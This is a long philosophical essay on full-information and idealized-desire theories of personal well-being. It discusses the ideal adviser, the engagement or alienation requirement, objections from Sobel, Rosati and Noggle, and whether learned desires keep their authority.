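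Baker aims this at theories, such as Smith's, that explain all reasons for action through ideal agents. He leaves open whether it affects accounts of a person's good such as Railton's. It probably does them little harm, because A+ has to want things for A, and we can want things without having a decision to make. A woman can wish that her brother would leave his job even though she is certain he won't. Baker also allows that an account like Brandt's, which depends only on which desires would survive full information, might escape the objection. The supposition in Harman's second fix seems harmless too. A+ only has to suppose that A doesn't know what A+ knows, which is true, so he doesn't have to ignore any fact about A.

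### What should A+ go by?

Neither fix specifies how A+ decides what to want for A. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) points out that wanting something for a person isn't the same as wanting what is good for her. John may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but for John's sake. We could require A+ to be benevolent towards A, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for A, and the account was meant to define what is good for A.

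Shemmer therefore looks for a standard that doesn't presuppose A's good. The wishes of A+ must be reasonable, A must be able in principle to accept them, and they must yield a definite answer. He tries four readings of Railton's formula:

1. **A+ wants A to have a certain desire, as things stand.** A is about to drink what he takes to be gin but is really bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. Nothing that A knows would explain his suddenly not wanting it, and Shemmer thinks it would be crazy for A+ to wish such a psychological leap on him.
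2. **A+ wants A to have it, supposing that A knows everything A+ knows.** This makes A identical to A+, which brings back the example version.
3. **A+ wants A to have it, supposing that A has learned that A+ wants this.** A's change of mind would now make sense, but we still don't know how A+ is to choose.
4. **A+ wants A to have it, supposing that A has learned this and that it would then be rational for A to adopt it.** A, or someone A has good reason to trust, must be able to see the justification.

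Shemmer thinks that only the last of these is coherent and definite, but that it conflicts with what we ordinarily believe about well-being. He imagines going to the latest Bond film because he is in the mood for an action movie. The film is good of its kind, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a drama. Most of us would say that the drama would have been better for him. But he couldn't have confirmed this beforehand from his own aims, since he wanted a good action movie and this was one. A+ therefore couldn't reasonably have wanted him to want the drama. For the same reason, A+ couldn't recommend vanilla ice cream to someone who had only tasted chocolate.

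Some of this is too strict. Railton lets A+ want A to *seek* something, so A+ can want A to put down the lemonade without wanting an inexplicable change in A's desires. In the film example, A presumably wanted to enjoy his evening, and A+ knows that A would have enjoyed the drama. Shemmer answers that an appeal to pleasure would be circular, because desire accounts are partly meant to explain what pleasure is. But if enjoying a film is roughly wanting the experience for its own sake while having it, A+ could predict A's enjoyment without assuming anything about A's good. A's friends might have predicted it too, and A could have believed them.

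This reply relies on A+ taking into account A's own wish to enjoy himself. Defenders of Williams can use this to object that the advice version stops idealization from altering A's situation, but not from altering what A+ wants for A. Suppose full information made the squash player's ideal self contemptuous of games, so that she wanted the player to give up squash. Her desire would show us an effect of full information, but perhaps nothing about the player's good. This problem is closely related to the conditional fallacy. The obvious way to prevent it is to require A+ to start from A's own desires and reason soundly from them, which is roughly what Williams had asked for.

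The countercharge applies to Railton if A+ can lose or gain basic desires, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* reports that Railton, when asked, said A+ can. The post shares Hubin's doubt that a desire has any authority just because information happened to trigger it. But if A+ had to keep A's basic desires, the post asks why we shouldn't skip A+ and say that A's good is whatever would best fulfill those desires.

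Tubert agrees that A+ should begin from A's desires but thinks we still need an adviser. Part of the squash player's situation is that she can't reason calmly. If she were reasoning calmly, she would no longer be in that situation, so we can't ask what she would then do in it. An adviser avoids this problem because the adviser can reason calmly about her situation while she remains in it.

### Lonnie's homesickness

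The same difficulty affects learned desires. Railton's traveller, Lonnie, is homesick as well as dehydrated. Railton thinks clear liquids would help with both, but suppose Lonnie recovers and still longs for home. Suppose also that becoming Lonnie-Plus removes this longing, because Lonnie-Plus has pictured the wet streets and the quarrelsome relatives so fully that home no longer attracts him. Lonnie has a free afternoon, which he could spend on a long call to his family or at a museum that Lonnie-Plus would love.

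The advice version now seems to face a dilemma. If Lonnie-Plus defers to Lonnie's homesickness and wants him to make the call, then removing the homesickness from Lonnie-Plus was unnecessary, because he could have wanted the same thing while still homesick. If Lonnie-Plus ignores the homesickness and wants Lonnie to visit the museum, then Lonnie's good no longer reflects what Lonnie cares about, and the alienation objection returns.

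Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, presents a similar problem. David is miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that if ideal David wants him to go because actual David already loves music, then what is good for David depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If only ideal David loves music, that gives actual David no reason to go. If we can't tell what ideal David would want, the account rests on unexplained personal desires and may be circular.

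Most idealized-desire theorists would readily accept that David's good depends on his state of mind, so that part of the argument is a bigger problem for Railton's realism about value than for them. Zhuang's claim about ideal David's love of music also seems hasty. David may be indifferent to music only because he has hardly heard any, in which case the festival might be to him what pineapple is to Sobel. Lonnie's case is harder to answer this way, because he knows his home very well and wants it.

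One defense of deference is that Lonnie-Plus, without the homesickness, may judge better how much it matters and what would relieve it. A homesick adviser could know that the longing will pass by Thursday and still be so gripped by it that he wants Lonnie to fly home at once. That seems true, but it gives Lonnie-Plus a reason to be free of homesickness without making the homesickness any less important for Lonnie. Similarly, doctors may treat pain better when they aren't in pain themselves, but their patients' pain still matters. Brandt wanted to deny authority to desires that wouldn't survive the facts, and on this defense Lonnie's longing keeps its authority although it didn't survive them.

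It also doesn't always seem alienating for A+ to oppose an attitude that A has learned. In another of Shemmer's examples, A hates gay people, and his hatred shapes his deepest emotions and most central desires. A+ has lost the hatred after two weeks stuck on an island with a gay man, and has come to think that a bigoted upbringing is limiting A's happiness. Few of us would complain that A+ has lost touch with what A cares about, or at least we wouldn't mind if he had.

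A+ can also take one of A's desires into account while wanting A to lose it. The man who fears all dogs because one bit him would be better off without his fear, but an afternoon at a kennel would do him no good while he still has it. A+ can want him to avoid the kennel today and to have lost the fear by next year. Similarly, Lonnie-Plus can want Lonnie to make the call and also to become less homesick. Railton's formula allows for this because it covers both what A+ would want A to want and what A+ would want A to seek.

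So the dilemma isn't exhaustive. But A+ still needs a way to decide which learned desires to indulge and which to discourage. He can't just discourage the ones he has lost, since he has lost the fear, the hatred and the homesickness alike. Tubert proposes a middle answer for reasons for action, which we can apply to well-being. She distinguishes motivated desires, which depend rationally on other desires, from unmotivated ones, which don't. A+ should treat A's unmotivated desires as part of A's circumstances and hold them constant. He can disregard a motivated desire if it rests on a false belief or on bad reasoning about means, or if the desire that once supported it has gone and A hasn't noticed.

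Lonnie's craving for milk is at least partly motivated, because he wants to settle his stomach and thinks milk will help. His longing for home is unmotivated, so Lonnie-Plus has to take it into account whether or not he shares it. Information still matters a good deal on this proposal, but it can no longer deprive an intrinsic desire of its authority.

The difficult cases are desires that have outlived their purpose. Tubert's rule is plausible for a man who still saves every receipt to satisfy an accountant he dismissed years ago. If we reminded him, he would probably throw them away. The cellist's original purpose has gone too, but he knows that and still wants to play. By Tubert's definition, his love of playing seems to have become unmotivated, since it no longer depends on the wish to please his mother. The same is true of the woman who loves turning taps. We can usually tell the two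 sorts of case apart with a single reminder, which works by showing people that they have overlooked something. Brandt's repeated picturing could go on to remove the cellist's love of playing too, even though he would no longer be overlooking anything.

Tubert's proposal may protect too many of a person's existing desires. Southwood warns of a "concessional fallacy", in which a theory gives wrong answers because it concedes too much to people as they are. He is discussing moral theories based on agreement, and he thinks Smith's advice version escapes the form of the problem he describes, since A+ can want A to give more to the poor than A ever will. But if A+ must hold all of A's unmotivated desires constant, and A is a bigot, then A+ must hold the bigoted desires constant too. A+ can want the hatred gone only if it gets in the way of other things A wants. It often will, because most people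 also want company and some peace of mind, but if A is contented and his friends all agree with him, A+ might have no such reason to want the hatred gone.

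## Must a person's good be something she can care about?

An adviser who sets out to serve A's concerns may acquire new concerns of her own as she becomes fully informed. Connie Rosati built an argument on this in a 1995 paper. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, illustrates the argument with a tactless woman who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. To understand the woman's situation fully, A+ must grasp how this makes the friends feel, which requires empathy the woman lacks. A+ may then want her to live a life of sympathetic attention to others. But the woman doesn't care about her friends' discomfort, and she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to.

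Rosati questions the idealized adviser's authority. Lonnie has good reason to listen to Lonnie-Plus about the milk, because they both want Lonnie to feel better. The tactless woman has no such reason to listen to an A+ whose wishes come from a concern she has never had. (In the same paper, Rosati also argued that no single adviser could fully appreciate such different lives.) The woman may still see the point of some of A+'s wishes without any empathy, for example if she dislikes eating lunch alone and tact would prevent it. The argument applies only to what A+ wants for her that doesn't serve concerns she already has.

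Norlin says it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their idealized selves wanted for them. I suspect that many would, and that the chocolate example makes the question look easier than it is. The chocolate-hater presumably knows what she is turning down, but the tactless woman doesn't. If three friends have stopped calling her, she may wonder what she is missing and want to hear from someone who could tell her.

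Norlin replies that Rosati's argument works only against accounts that require A+ to know everything about A's options. If A+ had to know only what A is capable of knowing, A+ wouldn't need emotional capacities that A lacks, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Norlin's restriction on the argument is fair, but it doesn't protect learned desires. Brandt already limits A+ to available information, and the cellist might still lose his love of playing just by going over facts from his own diary often enough.

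Rosati also objected that full-information accounts can't help someone decide what kind of person to be, because they identify her with her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are themselves part of a person's motivations. The tactless woman may admire considerate people and wish she were one of them, even though she doesn't care about other people's discomfort. In that case, one of her existing motivations already favors what A+ wants. But A+ then has authority only because the woman has this ideal, which a woman who prided herself on her brutal frankness would lack.

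Beaulieu adds that the changes caused by full information are beneficial, so they don't undermine A+'s authority. This is plausible for empathy, but as a general claim it needs a standard of benefit that doesn't come from A+ herself, since an A+ who had lost every attachment to her home might be delighted by the loss. If the standard comes from what A already cares about, we would need some other reason to welcome a change that removed one of her deepest concerns.

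A defender of A+ could also point out that people can benefit from things without recognizing it. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, describes John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When he gets some ordinary thing he wanted, he denies that it benefits him, but on a desire account it does. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a person must recognize her good as good. It answers Rosati less well, because John wanted the thing, whereas the tactless woman doesn't want a life of sympathetic attention to others.

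### Versions of the requirement

Rosati's argument relies on a form of the engagement requirement, and the choice of form matters a lot. The most demanding form requires that a person actually have a favorable attitude towards whatever is good for her. Fanciullo quotes a version from Dale Dorsey, on which something is good for a person only if she takes a valuing attitude "of the right sort" towards it.

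In 1996, Rosati worked through four versions that don't insist on an attitude the person already has. Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, sets them out, roughly as follows:

1. Simple: something can be good for A only if A is capable of caring about it.
2. Strict: it can be good for A only if she can care about it without any marked change in her present condition.
3. Stronger: it can be good for A only if, under appropriate conditions, she would care about it for her actual self, thinking of her actual self's position as one she is about to occupy.
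4. Two-tier: it can be good for A only if she would care about it in this way under certain conditions, and if, in ordinary good conditions, she would also care about what she would want under those conditions.

Sarch agrees with Rosati that the two-tier version is the best of these. He imagines a man who could care about making money only after a lobotomy. Because the man can care about it in that remote sense, the simple version allows money to be good for him now. The strict version excludes this but is too restrictive, because a person's present condition may be impaired. The stronger version allows for impairment by appealing to "appropriate" conditions, but it doesn't specify them. Sarch doesn't care what he would want if a religious cult had indoctrinated him, so those conditions should not count.

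The two-tier version lets the person choose the conditions, provided that she isn't asleep, drugged or hypnotized, is thinking calmly and rationally, and isn't overlooking readily available information. What a fully informed version of herself would want can help to determine her good only if she would care about it in that state. The wishes of the tactless woman's empathetic self therefore can't help to determine her good if she would still be indifferent to them.

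All these versions state a necessary condition for something to be good for a person. None implies that whatever she cares about is good for her, so the engagement requirement helps the cellist much less than we might expect. Suppose Brandt's procedure would remove his love of playing without replacing it. The desires that survived, perhaps for comfort and for his daughter's company, would be ones he already has. An account that counted only those desires would leave out what he loves most, but it wouldn't call anything good that he doesn't care about. So an account that only removes learned desires passes the simple and strict versions, and even the version that requires an actual attitude.

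Brandt's account can fail the requirement if new desires replace the old ones, because it also gives authority to desires his procedure would produce. Suppose the cellist would emerge from the procedure with a passion for tax law, which bores him now. Brandt's account would then conflict with the version that requires an actual attitude. It would also conflict with the strict version if it would take months of treatment to interest him in tax law. It would satisfy the simple version, because a man who would love tax law after treatment is capable of loving it. Whether it satisfied the stronger version would depend on whether the treatment counted as an appropriate condition.

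The two-tier version threatens Brandt's account more because it also tests the conditions under which someone would have the desires. The man who fears all dogs would probably care, on calm reflection, about what he would want after thinking carefully about his neighbor's Labrador. But if the cellist learned that he would stop loving the cello after repeatedly picturing his mother's applause, he might see this only as a reason not to picture it. Brandt's conditions would then fail the second part of Rosati's test. This wouldn't show that playing is good for the cellist, but Brandt could no longer deny that it is merely because his love of playing wouldn't survive those conditions.

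His answer may depend on how we phrase the question. If we asked whether he cares what he would want after fully facing the facts, he would probably say yes, since that sounds like a matter of honesty. But ordinary good conditions require him not to overlook readily available information, so it would be natural for him to ask what fully facing the facts involved.

### Rosati's five arguments

Rosati offered five arguments that some version of the requirement is true. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, rejects all of them.

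Rosati thinks the two-tier version would explain why someone who sincerely judges something to be good for her will normally have some inclination to pursue it, because it limits a person's good to things that matter to her. Sarch objects that people are often wrong about their own good. If a man wrongly believes that a juice fast will be good for him, we would expect him to feel some inclination to try it, just as if he were right. A restriction on what is really good for him can't explain that inclination, because the fast isn't good for him.

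Rosati also suggests that goodness for a person must be a matter of what motivates people, unless it is a peculiar property that we could never detect by observation. Sarch thinks this overlooks other possibilities. Philippa Foot, for example, tied what is good for a creature to the nature of its species, and we could investigate that by observation even if some members of the species had no interest in it. Rosati adds that nothing would have value in a world without creatures who could react to it. Sarch replies that such a world would have no salami either, yet being salami isn't a matter of what motivates anyone. He notes that nothing would be hairy in that world either, in case salami seems special because people make it.

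Suppose a person couldn't care about something under any conditions and concluded that it wasn't good for her. Rosati also asks what evidence anyone could produce to show that she was wrong. Sarch answers that this confuses convincing someone of a claim with having evidence that it is true. Perhaps nobody could convince her, but people fail to be convinced of many truths. Claiming that there could be no evidence at all assumes what Rosati is trying to prove.

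Rosati takes a fourth argument from David Velleman. We ought to care about our own good, at least other things being equal, and we can't be obligated to do what we are unable to do, so we must be able to care about our good. Sarch's counterexample is Jack, who is incapable of caring about opera but promises his girlfriend that he will care more about Wagner's operas. His promise gives him some obligation to do something he can't. Sarch also considers stronger kinds of obligation, and replies that a person may not be obligated, all things considered, to care about everything that is good for her. Even if she ought, for her own sake, to bring about whatever would be best for her, it may be better for her not to care about it too much, since people who strive for happiness often fail to get it.

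The fifth argument appeals to autonomy. It has to connect a person's right to run her own life with what is good for her, but exercising that right can be bad for her. We can respect a patient's refusal of an operation while thinking the operation would have done her good.

Sarch's replies seem to me largely successful, and his point about evidence may explain why the requirement feels so hard to deny. When we imagine telling someone that her good lies in something she could never care about, we imagine a conversation that achieves nothing. But the requirement could be true even if all five arguments for it fail. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, observes that people who find it compelling are rarely impressed by the alleged counterexamples, and that intuitions seem to differ in a way that argument may not resolve.

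Sarch also makes the more ambitious claim that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with the two-tier version. A desire account, for example, might conflict with it in the case of an ascetic who finds the satisfaction of desire repellent, however calmly he thinks and however much he learns. If getting what one wants is good for everybody, it is good for him, although he can't care about it in the way the two-tier version demands. Fanciullo, discussing similar cases, notes that the result depends on what a desire theorist calls good. The ascetic is a problem if the good is the state of wanting bread and getting it, but he may not be if the good is the bread itself, since he does want the bread.

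### When does the person have to care?

The cellist's childhood raises a different problem for desire accounts. At eight, he played only to please his mother, and we can suppose that a life in music did not appeal to him. If we count all the desires he has over his lifetime, practising was probably one of the best things he could have done, because of a desire he had not yet acquired.

Willem van der Deijl, whose argument Alwood discusses, focuses on this question of timing. A desire account can meet a narrow requirement that a good attract a person when it benefits her. The boy is not a counterexample, because the benefit comes later, when he loves to play. But van der Deijl argues that this narrow requirement permits significant alienation and gives desire accounts no advantage over hedonism, the view that well-being consists in pleasure. The desire account would fail a requirement that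 the good attract the boy when he is deciding whether to practise.

Hawkins thinks we should adopt the narrow requirement. Her example is Samia, who writes for a newspaper for the money. Samia takes no pleasure in writing, finds that it leaves her depressed and drained, and sees no value in it. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for her now, though it might be someday if she changed. Hawkins therefore requires that a person respond positively to a good at the time it benefits her, through either feelings or evaluative attitudes. The response needn't be constant, because a friendship can be good for someone while she is thinking about something else. If she doesn't know about the good, it is enough that she would respond positively if she did.

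Hawkins contrasts Samia with Maria, who would thrive as a writer if she could get through some excruciating early years. Persevering is good for Maria, but only as a means to what comes later. A man too depressed to respond positively to anything is a harder case, since Hawkins's requirement seems to imply that even his family's love isn't good in itself for him while the depression lasts. She doubts that anyone who remains aware of himself is ever that unresponsive. I find the implication uncomfortable but not absurd. His family's love may get him into treatment, and we can value it enormously for that.

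On Hawkins's version of the requirement, an account that only removes learned desires passes as long as the person responds positively to what remains. An account risks failing when A+ adds new desires, because, as Hawkins notes, someone could get what her informed self wanted for her and find no value in it. If Lonnie went to the museum that Lonnie-Plus would love and trudged through it thinking of home, the visit wouldn't be good in itself for Lonnie that afternoon.

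Alwood doubts that any theory can avoid alienation altogether. He separates four ideas that are often given the same name: that a good must fit the person, that she must not be alienated from it, that it must not leave her emotionally unmoved, and that she has the authority to decide what it is. He thinks the idea of fit is too metaphorical to settle much, and that the appeal to her authority begs the question against people who believe in objective goods.

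Alwood extends the case of John to show that everyone must accept some alienation. In the extended case, John's dogma leads him to regard every real benefit as a harm, and his emotions follow his opinions. Every theory has to allow that someone could be this badly mistaken about his own good. Alwood concludes that the most we could plausibly rule out is complete alienation. A desire theorist might say that nobody can be completely alienated from getting what he wants, but a hedonist can say much the same about pleasure.

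This seems right about John's beliefs. I am less sure that it removes the worry about Ann. John has the wrong theory about things he wants, but Ann doesn't want her job, family or religion at all. A+ could correct John's theory without changing any of his other desires, but would have to give Ann new desires before Ann could care about her religion.

### Attraction as a feeling

Fanciullo thinks that requiring people to value what is good for them is too strict. He imagines someone who constantly enjoys eating, dancing, reading and playing but doesn't value any of these experiences. It is hard to believe that this person's life is no better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. Infants, cats and dogs probably can't value anything, yet an infant's happiness is surely good for her. The two-tier version is even less plausible for infants, because a baby can't care about what she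 would want under other conditions.

He also thinks that requiring only a desire is too weak a requirement, if a desire is simply a tendency to act. Warren Quinn imagined a man whose state of mind disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, doesn't like flipping switches, and sees nothing good about turning the radios on. Similarly, Ann goes to her pointless meetings, so something must motivate her to go, but this doesn't make the meetings good for her.

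Fanciullo therefore proposes that something is good in itself for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling. The feeling can be slight and can take many forms, including enjoyment, liking, a pleasant mood or a yearning for one more cigarette. It doesn't have to be about the good thing. Someone might place no value on friendship and still have had a great deal of joy and affection from his friends. Fanciullo doesn't find it intolerably alienating to suppose that those friendships are good for him.

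Quinn's man closely resembles the woman who turns taps, but Fanciullo's version distinguishes them. She loves turning taps, so turning them could be good for her even when they are dry. Fanciullo's requirement might also soften Brandt's verdict on desires learned too firmly to fade. If such a desire had become a bare tendency, like the urge to turn on radios, Fanciullo could deny that satisfying it was good for anyone. The requirement has limits, however, because people can still feel the pull of a craving they hate. The man who drinks compulsively may yearn for a drink as strongly as any smoker does for a cigarette.

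An account that removes learned desires can pass Fanciullo's test as easily as Hawkins's, since the cellist will presumably feel something when he gets what he still wants. Tax law would fail the test if it bored him. His delight in playing is a clear case of felt attraction, but we can conclude that playing is good for him only if we also assume that getting something a person loves is at least somewhat good for her. Brandt denies this when the person would lose that love if she considered the facts.

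Some hybrid theories of well-being require engagement for only some benefits. They hold that some things are good for a person because they are worthwhile, and others only because she likes them. Hawkins mentions a stricter hybrid that Shelly Kagan considered, on which worthwhile things improve a person's life only if she enjoys them. On the looser theories, the tactless woman could benefit from a life of sympathetic attention to others even if it meant nothing to her, and benefit more if she came to love it.

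A looser hybrid could also protect some of what the cellist stands to lose. If playing music well is worthwhile, it can be good for him whether or not his love of it would survive Brandt's procedure. This doesn't help the woman at the tap, because the only thing worthwhile about turning a dry tap is that she likes it. For pleasures like hers, a hybrid theorist still has to decide whether what counts is her actual liking or whatever liking would remain after she faced the facts.

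## What would remain of a person without her learned desires?

A+ can settle what is good for A only if she is enough like A to speak for her. Idealization can threaten this likeness by adding so much experience that A+ no longer has an outlook of her own from which to choose, or by removing so much learning that she keeps only the drives that nearly everyone shares. Railton's account mainly runs the first risk, because his A+ knows everything, while Brandt's mainly runs the second.

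### Living every life

The best-known version of the first worry is in Sobel's 1994 paper *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls it the most serious objection in thirty years to subjectivism, the view that a person's attitudes determine what is good for her. Sobel, himself a subjectivist, makes four objections in the paper, which crazy88 and a co-author set out in order in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

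The first objection is that A has too many idealized selves. What a woman values changes over her life, and full information needn't erase the differences. Suppose she is fully informed at both twenty and sixty. At twenty she might want to keep touring with her band, and at sixty she might wish she had trained as a nurse. We could let one of these selves decide, but any choice of age looks arbitrary. We could combine their wishes, but then we would have to weigh her concerns at twenty against her concerns at sixty, which is hardly easier than weighing the concerns of two different people. Or we could hope that full information would bring them to agree, but that would need an argument.

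Sidgwick's formula picks her present age, since it asks what she would desire now. He chose the present so that her later corruption would not lower the standard. But next year she could apply the formula to what she would desire then, with equal justification. Preferences can also depend on which life a person leads. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married. If the preferences she would have in each life set the standard for that life, then whichever life she leads, the other would have been better for her.

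Sobel's next two objections are that nobody can properly judge certain lives without living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. Sobel later illustrated this with first kisses. A+ might try to compare all the first kisses open to A by having them one after another, but by the second she would already have been kissed. Whole lives raise the same problem. A woman who has never left her valley may be content partly because she has never pictured living anywhere else, and an A+ who remembers six other lives can't find out what that contentment is like.

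To avoid this, A+ could forget each life before she starts the next and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel considers this the most plausible way for her to get the experience she needs. His second objection is that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. Suppose A+ lives one devout life and one happy life as an atheist. During the devout life, prayer felt like a conversation with God. When she remembers it afterwards, she has also spent seventy years believing that there was no God to hear her, and she may no longer be able to tell how good it was.

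The third objection is that the process might drive A+ insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author point out that anyone similar enough to A to set the standard for A's good might go mad. If so, the stipulation leaves us with no suitable adviser.

Finally, A+ might decide that A would be better off dead. We might think the same about ourselves if an accident were going to damage our minds severely, and A is in roughly that position compared with A+. Sobel objects that A+ might decide this because A's life is so much poorer than her own, even if A's life is perfectly good.

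This resembles the case of the man who would rather die than lose mental capacity. In Harman's second fix, A+ supposes that she has always been in A's condition, so she no longer thinks she is about to suffer a loss. But what she has already enjoyed may still affect her. If a wine critic supposes that he has only ever drunk supermarket wine, it still won't taste as it did when he was twenty. Yet knowing better things needn't make anyone contemptuous of simpler ones. Plenty of adults are delighted by a child's puppet show for the child's sake, and whether A+ would be like them or like a jaded critic presumably depends on her temperament.

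The objections about madness and death are guesses about the psychology of a hypothetical being, so a defender can reasonably answer them with other guesses. The problem of comparing lives is more serious because it undermines what Sobel considers the best reason for idealizing, which is that it gives people an accurate sense of what their options would be like. If A+ can't forecast every option perfectly, that reason gives her preferences less support. Sobel said this in 2009, though he still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available.

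An idealized-desire account can limit the damage by not requiring a complete ranking. A+ could compare only the lives A is choosing between and rely on testimony where she can't have the experience, much as a childless woman can believe her friends about raising children. When two lives are so different that no amount of information would settle A's preference, perhaps neither is better for her. It seems acceptable to me for a theory of well-being to imply this about two first kisses, but it is more awkward for emigration or parenthood, where people badly want to know which life would be better and where the lives differ most.

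### An adviser with no personality

Rosati doubts that a single person could fully appreciate such different lives. Norlin explains Rosati's argument with ice cream. Someone can try licorice and then peach without acquiring new tastes, so she can compare them from a settled point of view. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no independent personality, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other.

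In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) draws on Rosati to show how idealization gets this far by plausible steps. We first fill in missing information and correct false beliefs. For example, Cathy's only reason for not wanting a cat is her false belief that she is allergic to them. We then add experience and training, because someone else would love opera if he heard some, or if he had the musical education to appreciate it. And a man may be too impatient to enjoy being a parent but would find it immensely rewarding if he became more patient, so it seems we should change his character too.

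But Noggle then asks which character A+ should have. If he became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might want an MBA. We can judge a belief false by a standard that doesn't depend on what is good for anyone, but we have no similar standard for judging which personality is correct. If we choose the personality that would make his life go best, we assume what the account was supposed to explain. If we consult every personality he could develop, including a Jesuit monk's and a neo-Nazi's, their wishes would help determine what is good for him.

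A defender could answer that A+ is only a metaphor for a set of corrected desires, so it doesn't matter whether one person could have all these outlooks. Noggle replies that the original problem remains, since a person's good would still depend on the desires of imaginary people very unlike that person. He suggests that the most sensible way to choose among those desires would be by their strength. That seems to make things worse, because the neo-Nazi might want his goals much more fiercely than anyone else wants theirs.

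Norlin observes that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine her adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such a person is impossible. And people do compare outlooks they can't have at the same time. A woman who has recovered from depression, for example, can remember that nothing seemed worth doing and still prefer her life now.

However, she makes it as someone who is well. If A+ relies on memory in this way, she must also have some personality when she finally chooses, and we have to decide whose. If she has A's own personality, she may never fully appreciate the lives that A isn't suited to, but at least she judges them as A would. If all the lives she has lived have shaped her, she may understand them better, but we have less reason to think that she speaks for A. So an ideal adviser may be possible after all, but the more fully she appreciates every life, the less we can learn about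 A in particular from her preferences.

If we asked A+ only which life felt best to live, and not which one she prefers, advisers with very different personalities might agree, since they would all be reporting the same feelings. But pleasure would then determine what was good for A, which is hedonism rather than a desire account.

### Taking the learning away

Brandt's A+ doesn't have to live any other lives, since she needs only the information available in her own time. But repeatedly facing that information could remove too many of her desires. The conditioning experiments suggest that learned likings can be hard to remove, but suppose the procedure removed them and every other learned desire. A+ would still get hungry and thirsty and dislike pain, and she would probably want some company. Noggle's list of desires that are probably hardwired into everyone includes food, love, self-esteem,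 achievement and pleasure.

Mark Murphy argues in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999) that desire accounts should drop the information condition. He compares the idealized self with the "unencumbered" self that Michael Sandel criticized in Rawls's theory of justice. Sandel rejected the idea that a person is separate from all her aims and attachments and could give up any of them without ceasing to be who she is. Sandel thought that some loyalties, such as those to a family or a faith, partly make us who we are, and that a person without any such loyalties would lack character rather than be especially free.

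An A+ who had lost all her learned desires would be literally unencumbered. Rawls at least had a reason to ignore people's particular attachments, because he wanted principles of justice that would be fair to everyone. An adviser on one woman's good seems to have the opposite task, since she needs to know and care about what makes that woman's life different from others.

Most of a person's desires come from learning. A baby may be born ready to love whoever looks after her, but she has to meet her mother before she can love her mother in particular. The same is true of the places, songs and people she loves later. The cellist may have been born with a temperament that made him likely to love some instrument, but he came to love the cello because of his childhood. A procedure that removed every learned desire would therefore remove every desire for a particular person or place, and leave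 only desires that many different things could satisfy.

This would change how A+ thought about A's brother. If A+ wanted company for A but had no special affection for him, she would want A to spend time with whoever was the best company. That might still be her brother, since he and A share a childhood and find the same things funny. But if a new neighbor would be slightly better company, A+ would have no reason to prefer the brother. Few people who have lost a brother would agree that equally good company could have replaced everything they lost.

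General desires also don't settle which ways of satisfying them would be good for a person. Noggle makes this point against accounts that try to explain a person's good entirely through general desires she actually has. A man who wants a minor political career would get one if he converted to an extreme racist ideology and rose through the Ku Klux Klan. We can't conclude that converting would be good for him, and the obvious explanation is that his other commitments make this way of getting a political career repellent to him. An A+ who had lost those commitments would need another reason to rule out the Klan.

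Two women with very different lives might both go through the complete procedure and be left with much the same drives. Either woman's A+ could then advise the other roughly as well as she could advise her original self. She would need to know the other woman's health, talents and temperament, but any competent adviser could learn those. It would then be hard to explain why each woman's good should depend on the wishes of her own idealized self.

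Shared drives are still important. A person in severe pain usually wants relief far more than to hear her favorite carol, and infants can do well or badly before they have learned to love much. So the A+ who remains after the procedure does value things, and we could trust her about hunger and pain. Particular loves matter more only when we ask what makes this woman's life good for her beyond what would be good for almost anyone.

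A person's learned desires don't all matter equally. A liking for condensed milk on Sundays is as particular and as learned as love for a brother, but she could lose the liking and hardly notice.

### A core of commitments

Noggle explains the difference by distinguishing desires that make up a person's self from those that don't. He says that an imagined change preserves a person's "integrity" if it preserves the concerns, attitudes and other mental states that constitute her identity. He means identity in a psychological sense, what her life is about and what she stands for. If Noggle became a neo-Nazi, he might still be the same human being, but Noggle as he is now couldn't identify with that person and would be disgusted to learn that this was going to happen.

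He pictures a person's desires as a web. Her core desires are at the center, and include the drives everyone has as well as her own values and projects. These support more specific desires further out. She might want above all to fight oppression, and therefore want to qualify as a lawyer, and therefore want to find her textbook this morning. A desire is core if she can't imagine it changing without imagining herself becoming a different sort of person. Whims and passing moods are at the edge, where they can change often without affecting the center.

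Noggle proposes idealizing a person's peripheral desires and leaving her central ones largely intact. Cathy's wish to avoid cats can be removed because it rests on a mistake and nothing important depends on it. Correcting it also brings what counts as good for her closer to what she cares about most. Noggle can answer Enoch's question of why a desire theorist should idealize at all without treating desires as detectors of value. He points out that truths hold for everybody, but what makes one person well off needn't do the same for another. So removing everything particular to a person's point of view is sometimes a good way to find out what is true, but we shouldn't expect it to improve our view of her good.

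On Noggle's account, if the cellist chose his town, his friends and his working hours to suit his playing, his love of playing is presumably part of his core, and it keeps its authority even if Brandt's procedure would destroy it. Noggle doesn't require core desires to be innate, so some learned desires have this authority and others don't.

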